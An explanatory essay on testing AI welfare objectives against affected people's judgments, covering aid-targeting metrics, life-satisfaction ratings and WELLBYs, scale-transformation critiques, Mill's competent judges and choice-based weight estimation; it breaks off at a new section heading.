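# Testing AI Welfare Objectives Against the Judgments of the People Affected

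## AI welfare objectives and what it means to validate them

A welfare objective is a goal, stated as something to increase, that an AI system pursues in order to make people better off. A system that allocates cash aid has one, and so does an assistant whose developer trains it to improve users' lives. Nobody can read "better off" from an instrument, so designers put a measurable quantity in its place, for instance household consumption or people's satisfaction with their lives. This quantity is the welfare metric, and it can be wrong. One way to find out is to ask the affected people, meaning everyone whose life the system's decisions change, whether or not they use it. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much the answers should count. (The welfare of AI systems themselves is a separate subject.)

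### A cash-aid system with the wrong metric

Governments in poor countries rarely know what each household consumes. Many use proxy means tests, predicting consumption from things that officials can verify, such as housing materials, and paying the households with the lowest predictions. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) extends this approach by using household surveys from 34 countries to learn a rule that sets payments of any size from households' observable traits. The rule is chosen to minimise whatever measure of poverty the designer picks. The most familiar measure is the poverty rate, the share of people who live below a line, here $2.15 a day.

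Suppose a village has five people, each living alone. One has $1.05 a day of her own and receives a grant of $1.00, which brings her to $2.05. The other four have $1.90 each. A system that minimises the poverty rate will take the dollar from the poorest villager and give 25 cents to each of the others, who then just reach the line. The budget has not changed, four people have left poverty, and the poorest has lost almost half of what she lived on. Two other common metrics give different verdicts on the same change:

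| Metric | Before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 100% | 20% | better |
| Total shortfall from the line (the poverty gap) | $1.10 | $1.10 | no change |
| Total log consumption, which counts a dollar for more the poorer its recipient | 3.29 | 3.11 | worse |

Economists have long known that minimising the poverty rate favours the "richest poor". *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* proves that this problem can persist when the system sees only proxies for consumption, and recommends minimising the poverty gap instead. In the village, where everyone's consumption is known, an extra dollar reduces the gap equally whichever poor person receives it. The gap is a better objective under uncertainty, because an extra dollar reduces the expected shortfall only if the recipient might still be below the line, so the money goes to the people most likely to be poor. In the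 survey data, policies that minimised the gap raised average log consumption by only 1% less than policies designed to maximise it. This result is reassuring, but it compares one consumption metric with another. Recipients had no say, and the paper concedes that local communities may understand poverty differently.

Jordan's cash-transfer programme, Takaful, is a working system of a related kind. It ranks eligible households with an algorithm that combines 57 weighted indicators of income and wealth. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the algorithm may treat a family as less needy the more water and electricity it uses, and owning an old car also counts against a family. A woman in one of the country's poorest villages, whose household lost its payments in 2022, said, "The car destroyed us." Her family used the car to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the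 diesel. The agency in charge replied that no indicator excludes a household on its own, though it acknowledged that owning a car less than five years old does. The World Bank, which finances the programme, called it one of the most redistributive and cost-effective in Jordan. Both sides could be right, since a ranking can reach poor people on average and still misjudge the family with the car. Human Rights Watch's 70 interviews are not enough to establish how often that happens, and the agency does not disclose the weights.

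### Metrics proposed for AI

Many AI products optimise for measures that track welfare less closely than consumption does. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) list adoption, engagement, productivity and financial return among the quantities AI systems optimise today. Engagement covers how long people spend with a product and how often they come back. It rises both when an assistant is useful and when a lonely user cannot stop using it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that retention targets reward continued use even where less of it would be better. They want developers to offer an opt-in mode judged by later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals.

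Surveys ask people directly about their welfare. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends that national statistical offices word the standard life-satisfaction question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". By 2023, close to 90% of OECD member countries, most of which are rich, were collecting life-satisfaction data, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). A similar question, the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, asks people to picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10 and say which step they stand on. The top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, so each respondent defines both ends of the scale.

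Other surveys ask about AI itself. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had had a positive overall influence on their lives, and about 4% said the influence was negative. To answer, respondents had to guess what their lives would have been like without AI.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how AI affects human well-being (IEEE, 2020). The standard covers twelve domains rather than a single question, and the 2020 edition is still current. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), members of the group that wrote the standard, list the domains in their paper *IEEE 7010* as affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction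 with life, and work. An organisation that follows the standard first questions users and anyone else the system might affect. It then picks indicators for a dashboard, collects data from people before and after they encounter the system and from similar people for comparison, changes the design in response to the results, and repeats the process.

The standard is voluntary, and there were no case studies of its use when it appeared. Schiff and colleagues give no weights for balancing a gain on one indicator against a loss on another, so an organisation whose dashboard shows better health and worse work has to decide for itself how to weigh them. A follow-on project, which IEEE approved in 2021 to help organisations apply the standard, also identifies indicators without setting metrics.

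The 2026 proposals use the term "flourishing". *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) defines it as the degree to which everything in a person's life, including their surroundings, is going well. The paper suggests evaluating AI products, ideally in randomised trials, with twelve survey questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security.

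Ruan and colleagues find surveys too slow and costly for companies that are adopting AI quickly, and add administrative and behavioural records. Their flourishing metrics cover six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. A weighted sum combines them,

F = w₁·physical + w₂·emotional + w₃·financial + w₄·relational + w₅·spiritual + w₆·planetary,

with weights that add up to 1. Dividing the change in F by the resources spent gives the "Return on Flourishing". Their worked case is an imaginary firm that brings generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises 15% and errors fall 12%, while workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. A conventional appraisal would pass the project. Ruan and colleagues would send it back for redesign, because their decision rule also requires that no dimension fall below an agreed threshold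 and no group suffer an unacceptable loss.

They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in the field. They also include F in an objective function for AI systems, with a weight that approaches 1 as material abundance grows, but insist that F is not a ready-made reward function. For now, it is safer to follow that caveat. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also calls for flourishing to become a technical target. But it warns against treating well-being as one objective to maximise and would leave its definition to users and communities.

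### What a validation can test

Validating a welfare metric means checking whether it ranks and weighs outcomes according to their effect on people's welfare. Much of the work that goes by similar names checks something narrower. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model of moral choices in humanitarian aid, reports that research on aid targeting largely measures error rates, meaning how often a programme wrongly pays or refuses households. If measured consumption determines which decisions were wrong, this research assumes that consumption is the right standard and cannot test it. The validation of AllotNet itself used a synthetic population whose properties the researchers had set. Such a test can show that a method recovers those properties, but not that any real person holds the values they represent.

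The most basic test is whether the metric goes up when people become better off and down when they become worse off. Some indicators fail this test because their direction is ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues give the example of support services, where more use may mean more distress or easier access.

The weights in a welfare metric matter when a change improves one part of a person's life and worsens another. Suppose a metric scores income and family time from 0 to 10 each, and a change adds 2 points of income and removes 1 point of family time. With equal weights, the metric rises by 0.5. With a weight of 0.3 on income and 0.7 on family time, it falls by 0.1. A change that improved both parts would raise the metric under either set of weights, so testing only such changes cannot show which set is wrong.

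A welfare objective also needs weights for gains to different people. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) used machine learning on a cash programme in Kenya to compare paying the most deprived people with paying those whom the money would help most. Under standard welfare criteria, targeting deprivation alone was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. The Kenyan data could not settle how redistributive those preferences ought to be.

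A metric can also fail because the same number can mean different things for different people or in different years. If a country's average life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7, people may feel better, or they may have changed what they mean by a 7, which researchers call rescaling. Objective measures have the same weakness. Takaful counts only the Jordanian members of a household, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three non-citizen children is counted as a household of one, the same as a single man, although their needs are very different.

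### Ratings and comparative judgments

A rating is a number that a person gives to one state of affairs, such as 7 out of 10 for life satisfaction. A comparative judgment is a person's statement that one state is better than, worse than or equal to another. It is easy to mistake a pair of ratings for a comparative judgment. For example, the OECD recommends the question "Overall, how satisfied with your life were you one year ago?" Someone who answers 6 for last year and 7 for today has given two ratings. The analyst concludes that her life improved by subtracting one from the other, but she might disagree if asked directly.

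Four kinds of comparison matter for testing a welfare metric:

- My life now against my life earlier. "Is your life better or worse than before the programme began?"
- Two options for my life. "Would you rather have the monthly payment or the training place?"
- My household against others. "Which is worse off, your household or the one next door?"
- Two distributions for a society. "Should the money go in equal shares to everyone, or in larger shares to the poorest half?"

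These judgments draw on different knowledge. People answer the question about earlier life from memory, and the one about options from experience or imagination. They must know their neighbours to rank households, while choosing between distributions depends on their sense of fairness as much as on facts. Developers who train assistants on approval collect a different kind of comparison, in which a rater picks the better of two answers without judging anyone's life.

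### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose the two-part metric gives equal weight to income and family time. Cash programme A scores 2 points higher than programme B on income and 1 point lower on family time, so the metric ranks A above B. Of 100 people who have lived under both programmes, 70 prefer A.

The majority ranks the two programmes in the same order as the metric. Chance is a poor explanation for that majority, since if all 100 people had tossed coins, 70 or more would have landed on A only about once in 25,000 tries. But the result is much weaker evidence for the metric, because a metric that ranked programmes by a coin toss would also have put A first half the time. Such a metric would match the majority on ten separate pairs only once in 1,024 tries, so a serious test needs many pairs.

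The vote is weak evidence about the weights, because any weight on income above one third puts A ahead and fits the 70 votes equally well. Having people vote on pairs with other trade-offs would narrow the range. Researchers use this method to estimate weights from choices.

Strength of preference is missing too. If each of the 70 would give up $5 a month to keep A, and each of the 30 would give up $50 to return to B, the majority would give up $350 in total and the minority $1,500. Dollars are an imperfect measure, because a poor person who cares a great deal may have little to offer.

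Whether the 30 votes against A count against the metric depends on what it is meant to measure. If it measures an average for the whole group, that average can rise even though 30 people lose, so their votes don't contradict it. But if it scores each person separately and rated A higher for all 100, either the metric was wrong about those 30 people or they were wrong about themselves. It also matters who the 30 are. If most of them are women who lost family time, a designer would need to know that, and the count of 70 votes for A doesn't show it.

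A sample of people who lived under both programmes does not include everyone affected. Some people will have moved away or died before the survey, and young children cannot answer it. Neighbours who received neither programme may have paid higher prices because of one of them.

There are four positions on how much the 70 votes should count. Supporters of life-satisfaction ratings hold that people's overall ratings of their own lives are reliable enough to use as the metric. Supporters of direct comparison hold that a metric is trustworthy if it matches the judgments of people who know both alternatives. Critics of self-report argue that deprivation, habit and poor memory distort both ratings and comparisons, and would rely on objective measures such as consumption, assets or mortality. Advocates of community criteria want the affected people to decide what counts as a good or a poor life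 before anyone measures it.

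## The case for life-satisfaction ratings

A life-satisfaction rating needs no weights from a designer, because the person giving it does the weighing. Someone who rates her life 7 out of 10 has already weighed her job, her marriage and her bad back by how much each matters to her. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares charities by their effect on wellbeing, says part of the appeal of treating life satisfaction as welfare is that people decide for themselves what counts towards a good life. The economists Richard Layard, Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel want governments to judge public spending by how much it adds to people's life satisfaction.

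Ratings also cover things that economists cannot price from behaviour. Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose. But *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often choose with poor information or under temptation. There are also no choices to observe for some goods, such as a job, which nobody buys at a posted price. With survey data, a researcher can compare the satisfaction people lose when out of work with the satisfaction they gain from extra income, and work out how much income would make up for unemployment.

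People also answer the question quickly, taking a median of 6.5 seconds in a British pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute. In the large British, German and Australian surveys analysed in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022), only about 2% of respondents skipped questions of this kind. Governments already use the answers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) gives the example of the UK Treasury's 2021 Green Book, the manual British officials use to appraise spending. Getting people to take the survey at all is harder. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the response rate for the UK statistics office's wellbeing questions was 17% in early 2023, and the people who did not respond may live quite differently from those who did.

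### The WELLBY

Supporters compare programmes of different sizes and lengths by counting WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life-years. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Suppose a training programme costs $24,000 and raises 40 people's ratings from 5 to 6.5 for two years. It produces 40 × 1.5 × 2 = 120 WELLBYs, at $200 each. A cash programme that costs $45,000 and raises 300 people's ratings by half a point for one year produces 150 WELLBYs, at $300 each. An AI system told to maximise WELLBYs would fund the training first.

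A sum of life-satisfaction ratings counts each point equally, whoever gains it. Raising one person from 2 to 4 counts the same as raising two people from 8 to 9. The designer has to add any extra weight for the person at 2.

Adding up years also assumes that a rating describes the current year. Researchers disagree about this, sometimes over the same survey question. Benjamin and colleagues show that some treat the answer as a measure of current welfare and others as a measure of lifetime welfare. Suppose a woman gets a permanent post and her rating rises from 5 to 7 because she is thinking of the secure years ahead. If she stays at 7 for ten years, adding up the yearly gains gives 20 WELLBYs but counts part of the same future repeatedly.

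### Reliability and prediction

People whose lives have not changed should give much the same life-satisfaction rating twice. Krueger and Schkade (2008), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. Their two life-satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A diary measure of the women's feelings over a day, pleasant minus unpleasant, was slightly more reliable, at 0.64. Both figures are low compared with those for income or education. Most of the noise cancels out in an average over thousands of people, so a statistics office can still use the ratings. But an assistant that adjusted its behaviour to one user's weekly rating would often be responding to noise.

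These diaries can also help check life-satisfaction ratings, though supporters don't expect the two to match. For example, a new mother may have a month of miserable nights and still be delighted with her life.

Later behaviour gives a harder test, because people who are unhappy with a situation tend to leave it. Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that interview the same people every year, over as many as 34 years. They tested how well people's satisfaction with their housing, partner, job or health in one year predicted a house move, separation, job change or hospital stay by the next. They then compared the model using this single rating with one using a group of variables, including household income, employment status, marital status, number of children and education. Both models also adjusted for age and for each person's own average rate of leaving.

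The single satisfaction rating predicted better than the whole group of variables in 9 of the 12 comparisons. For British job changes, it explained 4.4% of the variation, against 2.0% for the group. Most margins were much smaller (19.3% against 19.1% for Australian separations), and the group predicted better for Australian house moves and for hospital stays in Britain and Australia. More strikingly, the chance of leaving fell by a roughly constant amount with each extra point of satisfaction. People inventing their ratings would not produce that pattern in three countries and four areas of life.

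However, these were ratings of a job or a marriage, and a welfare metric needs ratings of a whole life. The two kinds of rating can predict behaviour in opposite directions. Using German data from 2005 to 2015, Till Kaiser, Hennecke and Luhmann (2020) report in *The interplay of domain-and life satisfaction in predicting life events* that people with higher life satisfaction were more likely to change jobs than others who were equally satisfied with their work. The likely reason is that they had the means to do so. (Till Kaiser is not Caspar Kaiser, who co-wrote the paper with Oswald and contributed to most of the other defences of ratings described here.) Caspar Kaiser and Oswald also note that nobody yet knows whether their pattern holds in poorer countries, where a cash-aid system would mostly operate.

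### Three assumptions behind an average

Even if ratings carry information, averaging and adding them requires three further assumptions. The steps on the scale must be equal, so that going from 4 to 5 is as large a gain as going from 8 to 9. The scores must be comparable, so that one person's 6 means the same as another's. And to value extra years of life, an analyst must know the neutral point, the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing.

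The Happier Lives Institute tried out questions on all three with 128 people in the UK, as a pilot for a larger survey. To test for equal steps, it showed participants several ways of spacing the scale and asked which was closest to their own, and 56.2% chose the evenly spaced one. People may not know how they use a scale, so the researchers also asked for ratings of things that can be measured. Participants rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then said which heights they would call a 0, a 5 and a 10. The averages were 138, 169 and 197 centimetres, which are close to evenly spaced. For income, the averages were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, which are unevenly spaced, although a few enormous answers inflated the top figure. If an extra pound matters less to the rich, steps that are uneven in pounds could be even in welfare, so the income result may not reveal a fault in the ratings.

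The sample was too small to test whether groups of people use the scale differently, and methods for correcting such differences require their own assumptions. But participants did disagree about what a 10 meant, with 34.4% choosing the most satisfied any human could possibly be and 42.2% choosing the most satisfied they personally could become. Such differences average out in a large sample if they are random, but if poorer people more often rate themselves against their own maximum, their scores will look too high compared with those of the rich.

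The neutral point was the least settled result. On average, participants said their own lives would stop being worth living at a score of 1.3, but they gave a score of 5.3 to someone exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied, though the two scores might be expected to coincide. Layard and his co-authors put the neutral point at 0, and an unpublished British survey of 75 people that Krekel and Frijters cite put it at about 2.

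The location of the neutral point matters a great deal for a system that chooses between improving lives and extending them. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute, one programme raises the life satisfaction of 100 people from 6 to 8 for a year, a gain of 200 WELLBYs wherever the neutral point lies. Another gives 100 people at 6 one more year of life. That year is worth 600 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, 470 if it is 1.3, and only 70 if it is 5.3. The first programme produces more WELLBYs if the neutral point is above 4. The researchers do not think a survey can settle where the neutral point lies, because that depends partly on what one takes welfare to be.

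### Bond and Lang's objection

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang attack the assumption of equal steps. Happiness surveys often offer a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". The order is clear but the distances are not. In this invented example, the only difference between the last two columns is the score for "pretty happy":

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 0, 1, 2 | Average with scores 0, 1.5, 2 |
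|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Group B | 14% | 76% | 10% | 0.96 | 1.34 |

Group A is happier on average if "pretty happy" lies halfway between the other two answers, but group B is happier if it lies closer to "very happy", with a score above about 1.11. The answers don't show which score is right.

Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, go further. In one of their examples, 20% of group A are very happy, 25% pretty happy and 55% not too happy, while the figures for group B are 15%, 30% and 55%. Any scores that rise with happiness give A the higher average. But each answer covers a range of feeling. Bond and Lang assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and that everyone answers "pretty happy" from 0 to 1 and "very happy" above 1. The curves that fit the answers have averages of −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B,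 which makes B the happier group. Fewer people in A give the middle answer, so its curve has to be wider. Since more than half of the group lies below 0, the extra width lowers its average.

Bond and Lang prove that whenever two such curves differ in width, as they always do in practice, some stretching of the happiness scale fits the answers equally well and reverses the order of the averages. In the 2019 published version of their paper, they reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible.

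### The reply

A reversal that is mathematically possible may still require people to use the scale in a bizarre way. On this point, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, found a simple test for when new scores can reverse a result. The test cuts the scale between each pair of adjacent steps and compares the two groups' shares below the cut. If the same group has the larger share at every cut, no scores that keep the answers in order can change which group is ahead. In the table above, A has the larger share at the lower cut (30% against 14%) and B at the upper one (90% against 70%), so new scores can reverse the result.

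Bond and Lang's own example passes the test. The groups are level at the lower cut, and B has the larger share at the upper one, 85% against 80%. Putting B ahead requires an assumption about how happiness varies among people who gave the same answer, which the survey did not record. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative. An eleven-point scale also leaves less room for hidden variation than a three-point one. When Kaiser and Vendrik applied both methods to German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all their variables of interest.

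Whether a reversal is plausible depends on how people space the numbers on the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur examined this with a survey of 1,127 people in the US and the UK, reported in a 2026 revision of their paper. Respondents rated their lives and then dragged markers along a line to show how far apart the numbers had been in their minds. The researchers scored the spacing from 0, for perfectly even steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. The average was about 0.17, and roughly 36% of the respondents who passed the checks wanted perfectly even steps. Three other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their height and weight with the actual figures, mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17.

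They then re-ran more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of these, some way of spacing the points on the scale could reverse the sign. When the spacing could be no more uneven than the average respondent's, the share fell to 25%, and almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings reversed.

Bond and Lang can answer that this sort of evidence always takes its scale from something else. They accept that researchers could set the size of the steps between ratings by tying happiness to an outcome, but the conclusions may then depend on which outcome they choose. Kaiser and Oswald's straight lines are open to this objection, because they show equal steps in feeling only if each equal drop in satisfaction adds equally to the chance of leaving. The markers avoid that problem but rely on people's own accounts of how they chose their ratings.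 Methods with such different weaknesses could all be wrong in the same direction, but that seems unlikely. When the original result was strong, the reply to Bond and Lang is convincing on whether a change makes people more or less satisfied.

The case for life-satisfaction ratings is much less convincing on how much one thing matters compared with another. Across nine studies that covered both unemployment and income, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the ratio between the two effects could vary from 2 to 5, depending on which plausible spacing they assumed between points on the rating scale. Since the studies measure income on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 2 means that making up for unemployment takes about seven times a person's income, and a ratio of 5 means almost 150 times. Their American sample of 1.2 million people gives a narrower range. For someone on the median income of $54,000,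 the yearly compensation is about $226,000 if the points are evenly spaced, and between $186,000 and $312,000 if the spacing is plausibly uneven. An AI system that divides a budget between job placements and cash grants needs this number, but the ratings leave it uncertain by more than $100,000.

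## The case for asking people to compare

Life-satisfaction ratings leave a designer unsure how much cash would make up for a lost job. Someone who has lived both with the job and with the cash instead could say which she prefers, and her answer would not depend on how she spaces the points on a scale. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill relied on this kind of comparison in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that "all or almost all who have experience of both" prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it.

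### Mill's competent judges

Mill was answering the charge that a morality founded on pleasure is fit only for pigs. He argued that people who know both intellectual and bodily pleasures prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even if it brings more discontent. No intelligent person, he thought, would agree to become a fool, however satisfied. The fool may disagree, but fools and pigs "only know their own side of the question".

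Mill would therefore disagree with anyone who uses life satisfaction as the metric. A dissatisfied Socrates might rate his life 4 out of 10, and a satisfied fool might rate his 9. Mill thought that people with few wants have the best chance of satisfying them all, but he called the result content, not happiness. An AI system that maximised ratings would have a reason to turn Socrates into the fool if it could, but that change would fail Mill's test because Socrates would refuse it.

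The argument assumes that how good a pleasure is, as a pleasure, depends on the experience of having it, not on its consequences or moral merit. Only people who have had both of two pleasures can therefore know which is better. The argument also assumes that their preference shows what they know, as long as they can still enjoy both and are not acting from duty or temptation. If they disagree, the majority's judgment is final because nobody is better placed to decide.

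Mill defended the last step by pointing out that the amount of pleasure raises the same difficulty as its quality. To find out which of two pains is sharper, we have to ask people who have felt both. A respondent who rates her life from 0 to 10 also has to compare it with something to pick a number, and the number doesn't reveal what that was. This weakens a possible reply from supporters of ratings, that the scale measures the amount directly.

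Mill added that some pleasures are so superior that competent judges would not give them up for any quantity of the others. On one reading, the smallest amount of a higher pleasure outweighs any finite amount of a lower one. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, argues that the case for this reading needs evidence beyond this passage. If that reading were right, no ordinary weighted sum could represent such a preference, since enough of the lower pleasure would always outweigh the higher one.

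One objection is that few people have experienced both options. Socrates has enjoyed simple pleasures, but he has never lived a life of nothing else. Nobody has lived two whole lives, and nobody has lived under a welfare programme before it starts. The best reply is to ask for more modest comparisons. A pilot could give the same people six months of cash and six months of training, then ask which they would rather continue. Even then, people who have tried both options may differ from everyone else, just as villagers who moved to the city and came back may differ from the majority who never wanted to leave.

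Experience can also change a person's ability to judge. Mill considered people who start out with noble enthusiasms and later sink into idleness, apparently choosing the lower pleasure after trying both. He argued that they had lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasure before they gave themselves up to the lower one, because the capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant" that dies when people's work and company give them no chance to use it. He explained temptation differently, saying that people often take the nearer good while knowing it is the lesser, as when they ruin their health through indulgence.

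Both replies are plausible, but together they may make the test impossible to fail. If anyone who prefers the lower pleasure must be weak or incapable, no vote could count against Mill. A fair test needs a way to decide who is competent before looking at how they vote.

Varying the order in which people try the options also helps. Suppose 50 people work a four-day week and then a five-day week, and another 50 do the reverse. If 70% of each group prefer four days, the order made no difference. If 80% of each group prefer whichever week they had last, the combined vote is a tie, and people have mainly reported what they were used to. This design does not correct for errors of memory or for preferences that deprivation has already shaped.

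### Would people choose what makes them happier?

If people always chose what they thought would make them happiest, choices and ratings would differ only because of bad predictions and the way people use rating scales. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this with 2,699 Americans: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one question, participants considered two jobs that differed only in pay and sleep: one paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and the other paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Most participants said both which job would make them happier and which they would choose.

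The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but the rate varied greatly with the decision. These are the results for some of the students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way:

| First option or second option | Same option for both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
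| Family visit or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Selective college or more sociable one | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The researchers included the fruit as a check on their method, since little besides enjoyment is at stake. The disagreements elsewhere were lopsided, whereas careless answers should have produced disagreements equally in both directions. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness. The two answers differed most in the kinds of decisions that students had listed as important.

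To find out what else people wanted, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. The students' own happiness predicted their choices far better than any other single aspect. When they expected options to make them equally happy, they tended to choose those that offered more purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. For the choice between passion and career, happiness alone explained 24% of the variation in answers, and adding the other aspects raised that to 37%.

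Some psychologists consider such gaps mistakes because they think people give too little weight to how they will feel when choosing. Only 7% of the students asked said any gaps in their own answers were mistakes, though 23% thought they might regret them. This is weak evidence against the psychologists, because people who choose badly often don't know it. But it does show that most of the students did not regard happiness as the only sensible aim. Many said they had weighed their own happiness against their family's, or short-lived happiness against a long-term goal.

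The 83% figure needs careful interpretation because all the choices were hypothetical and participants predicted their happiness instead of reporting it afterwards. Asking the same person both questions also seems to have widened the gap between the answers. In the scenarios that the researchers also gave to people who answered only one question, the average difference in support for an option was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 when different people answered each. On the other hand, the happiness questions were themselves comparisons, so they avoided the problem of people using a 0 to 10 scale differently. Ordinary ratings might match choices less well.

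The results give some support to life satisfaction as a measure. In the Denver sample, people's answers about which option would make them more satisfied with life differed from their choices only 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. But if people's real choices and felt satisfaction differ in the same way as their survey answers about money, ratings understate how much people want income. Sums calculated from ratings, such as the income needed to make up for unemployment, would then be higher than the sums people would accept.

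### Turning choices into weights

A designer can estimate the weights in a metric from people's choices, usually with a logit model. The model gives each option a value V, the weighted sum of its features, and assumes that the further one option is ahead, the more often people pick it:

share choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Rearranging the formula shows that the difference in value is the natural logarithm of the odds:

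V_A − V_B = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose 75% of people choose one more point of health over one more point of satisfaction. The odds are 3 to 1, so the weight on health exceeds the weight on satisfaction by ln 3, about 1.10. Many pairs of weights have that difference, such as 1.10 for health and 0 for satisfaction, or 5.10 and 4.00. If, in a second comparison, people split evenly between two points of satisfaction and one of health, those options have the same value, so health must weigh twice as much as satisfaction. The only weights that fit both results are 2.20 for health and 1.10 for satisfaction.

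A metric with equal weights fails to match people's choices on either pair. It scores the first pair as a tie, although three-quarters of people chose health. In the second pair, it scores the two points of satisfaction higher, but people were evenly divided.

The estimated weights can also turn out to be wrong, because they predict choices people haven't made yet. Three points of satisfaction are worth 3.30 and one point of health is worth 2.20, so the prediction is that 75% of people will choose the satisfaction. If only 55% do, some part of the weighted sum is wrong, perhaps because the third point of satisfaction matters less than the first.

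Careless answers pull every share towards 50% and so shrink the weights, which makes their ratio of 2 to 1 more informative than their values of 1.10 and 2.20. The same pooled result could also arise because everybody leans towards health, or because three-quarters of people always choose it and the rest never do. Distinguishing these cases requires several choices from each person.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues estimated weights on a much larger scale in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012; journal version 2014). They collected 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and their main analysis covered 4,608 Americans. Each participant faced 30 choices between two options that differed on two to six randomly chosen aspects over the next four years. One option might make a person's health "somewhat higher", while the other might make her sense of purpose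 "much higher". Some choices were about the participant's own life, and others were votes on national policies that would affect everyone.

Because the survey also recorded how strongly people preferred an option, the main estimates came from a linear regression and not a logit model. When the researchers reduced the answers to simple choices and used a logit model, the weights were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99. A weight of 0.42 means that switching which option is "much higher" on an aspect moves the average answer by 42% of the distance between "much prefer" one option and "much prefer" the other. Some of the weights were:

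| Aspect | Choices about own life | Votes on policy for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of self and family | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Health | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Being a good person, living by one's values | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Having options and the freedom to choose | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Feeling happy | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Rating on the Cantril ladder | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Social status | −0.06 | not included |

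Participants gave health more weight than life satisfaction. If they had cared only about being satisfied with their lives, an option's effect on health would not have mattered to them once they knew its effect on satisfaction. A supporter of ratings can reply that participants who saw both in the same table may have taken "satisfaction" to mean satisfaction with everything except health. The researchers recognised this risk of overlap, and when they left out the choices involving overall evaluations such as life satisfaction, the remaining weights barely changed. This makes the weight on health more credible but does not show how participants understood satisfaction.

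The low weight on the Cantril ladder suggests that results can depend on how a question is worded. Like the satisfaction question, the ladder asks for an overall judgment of one's life, and Benjamin and colleagues had expected it to rank high. They suggest that participants may have read it as a question about their position relative to other people. The negative weight on status is also suspicious, given much other evidence that people care about status. Participants may have stated the preferences they would like to have. Benjamin and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a fault, since an objective based on considered preferences might be better than one based on habits.

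Their design partly addresses the objection that few people know both options. It focuses on small changes to a person's current life, which she can imagine more reliably than an unfamiliar one. But the resulting weights apply only to lives similar to her current one. Suppose a woman has 5 points each of health and income and gives them equal weight. If her health falls to 1 and her income rises to 10, her total rises from 10 to 11. Yet she may be much worse off, because health matters more to her now that she has so little. The researchers therefore want governments to re-estimate the weights regularly.

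An AI developer could not simply copy the table into a welfare objective. The weights apply to steps such as "somewhat higher", not to points on any health or satisfaction scale. They also average over people who disagree. Liberals and conservatives gave similar weights in choices about their own lives, but in the policy votes, the condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives.

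### Gambles between lives

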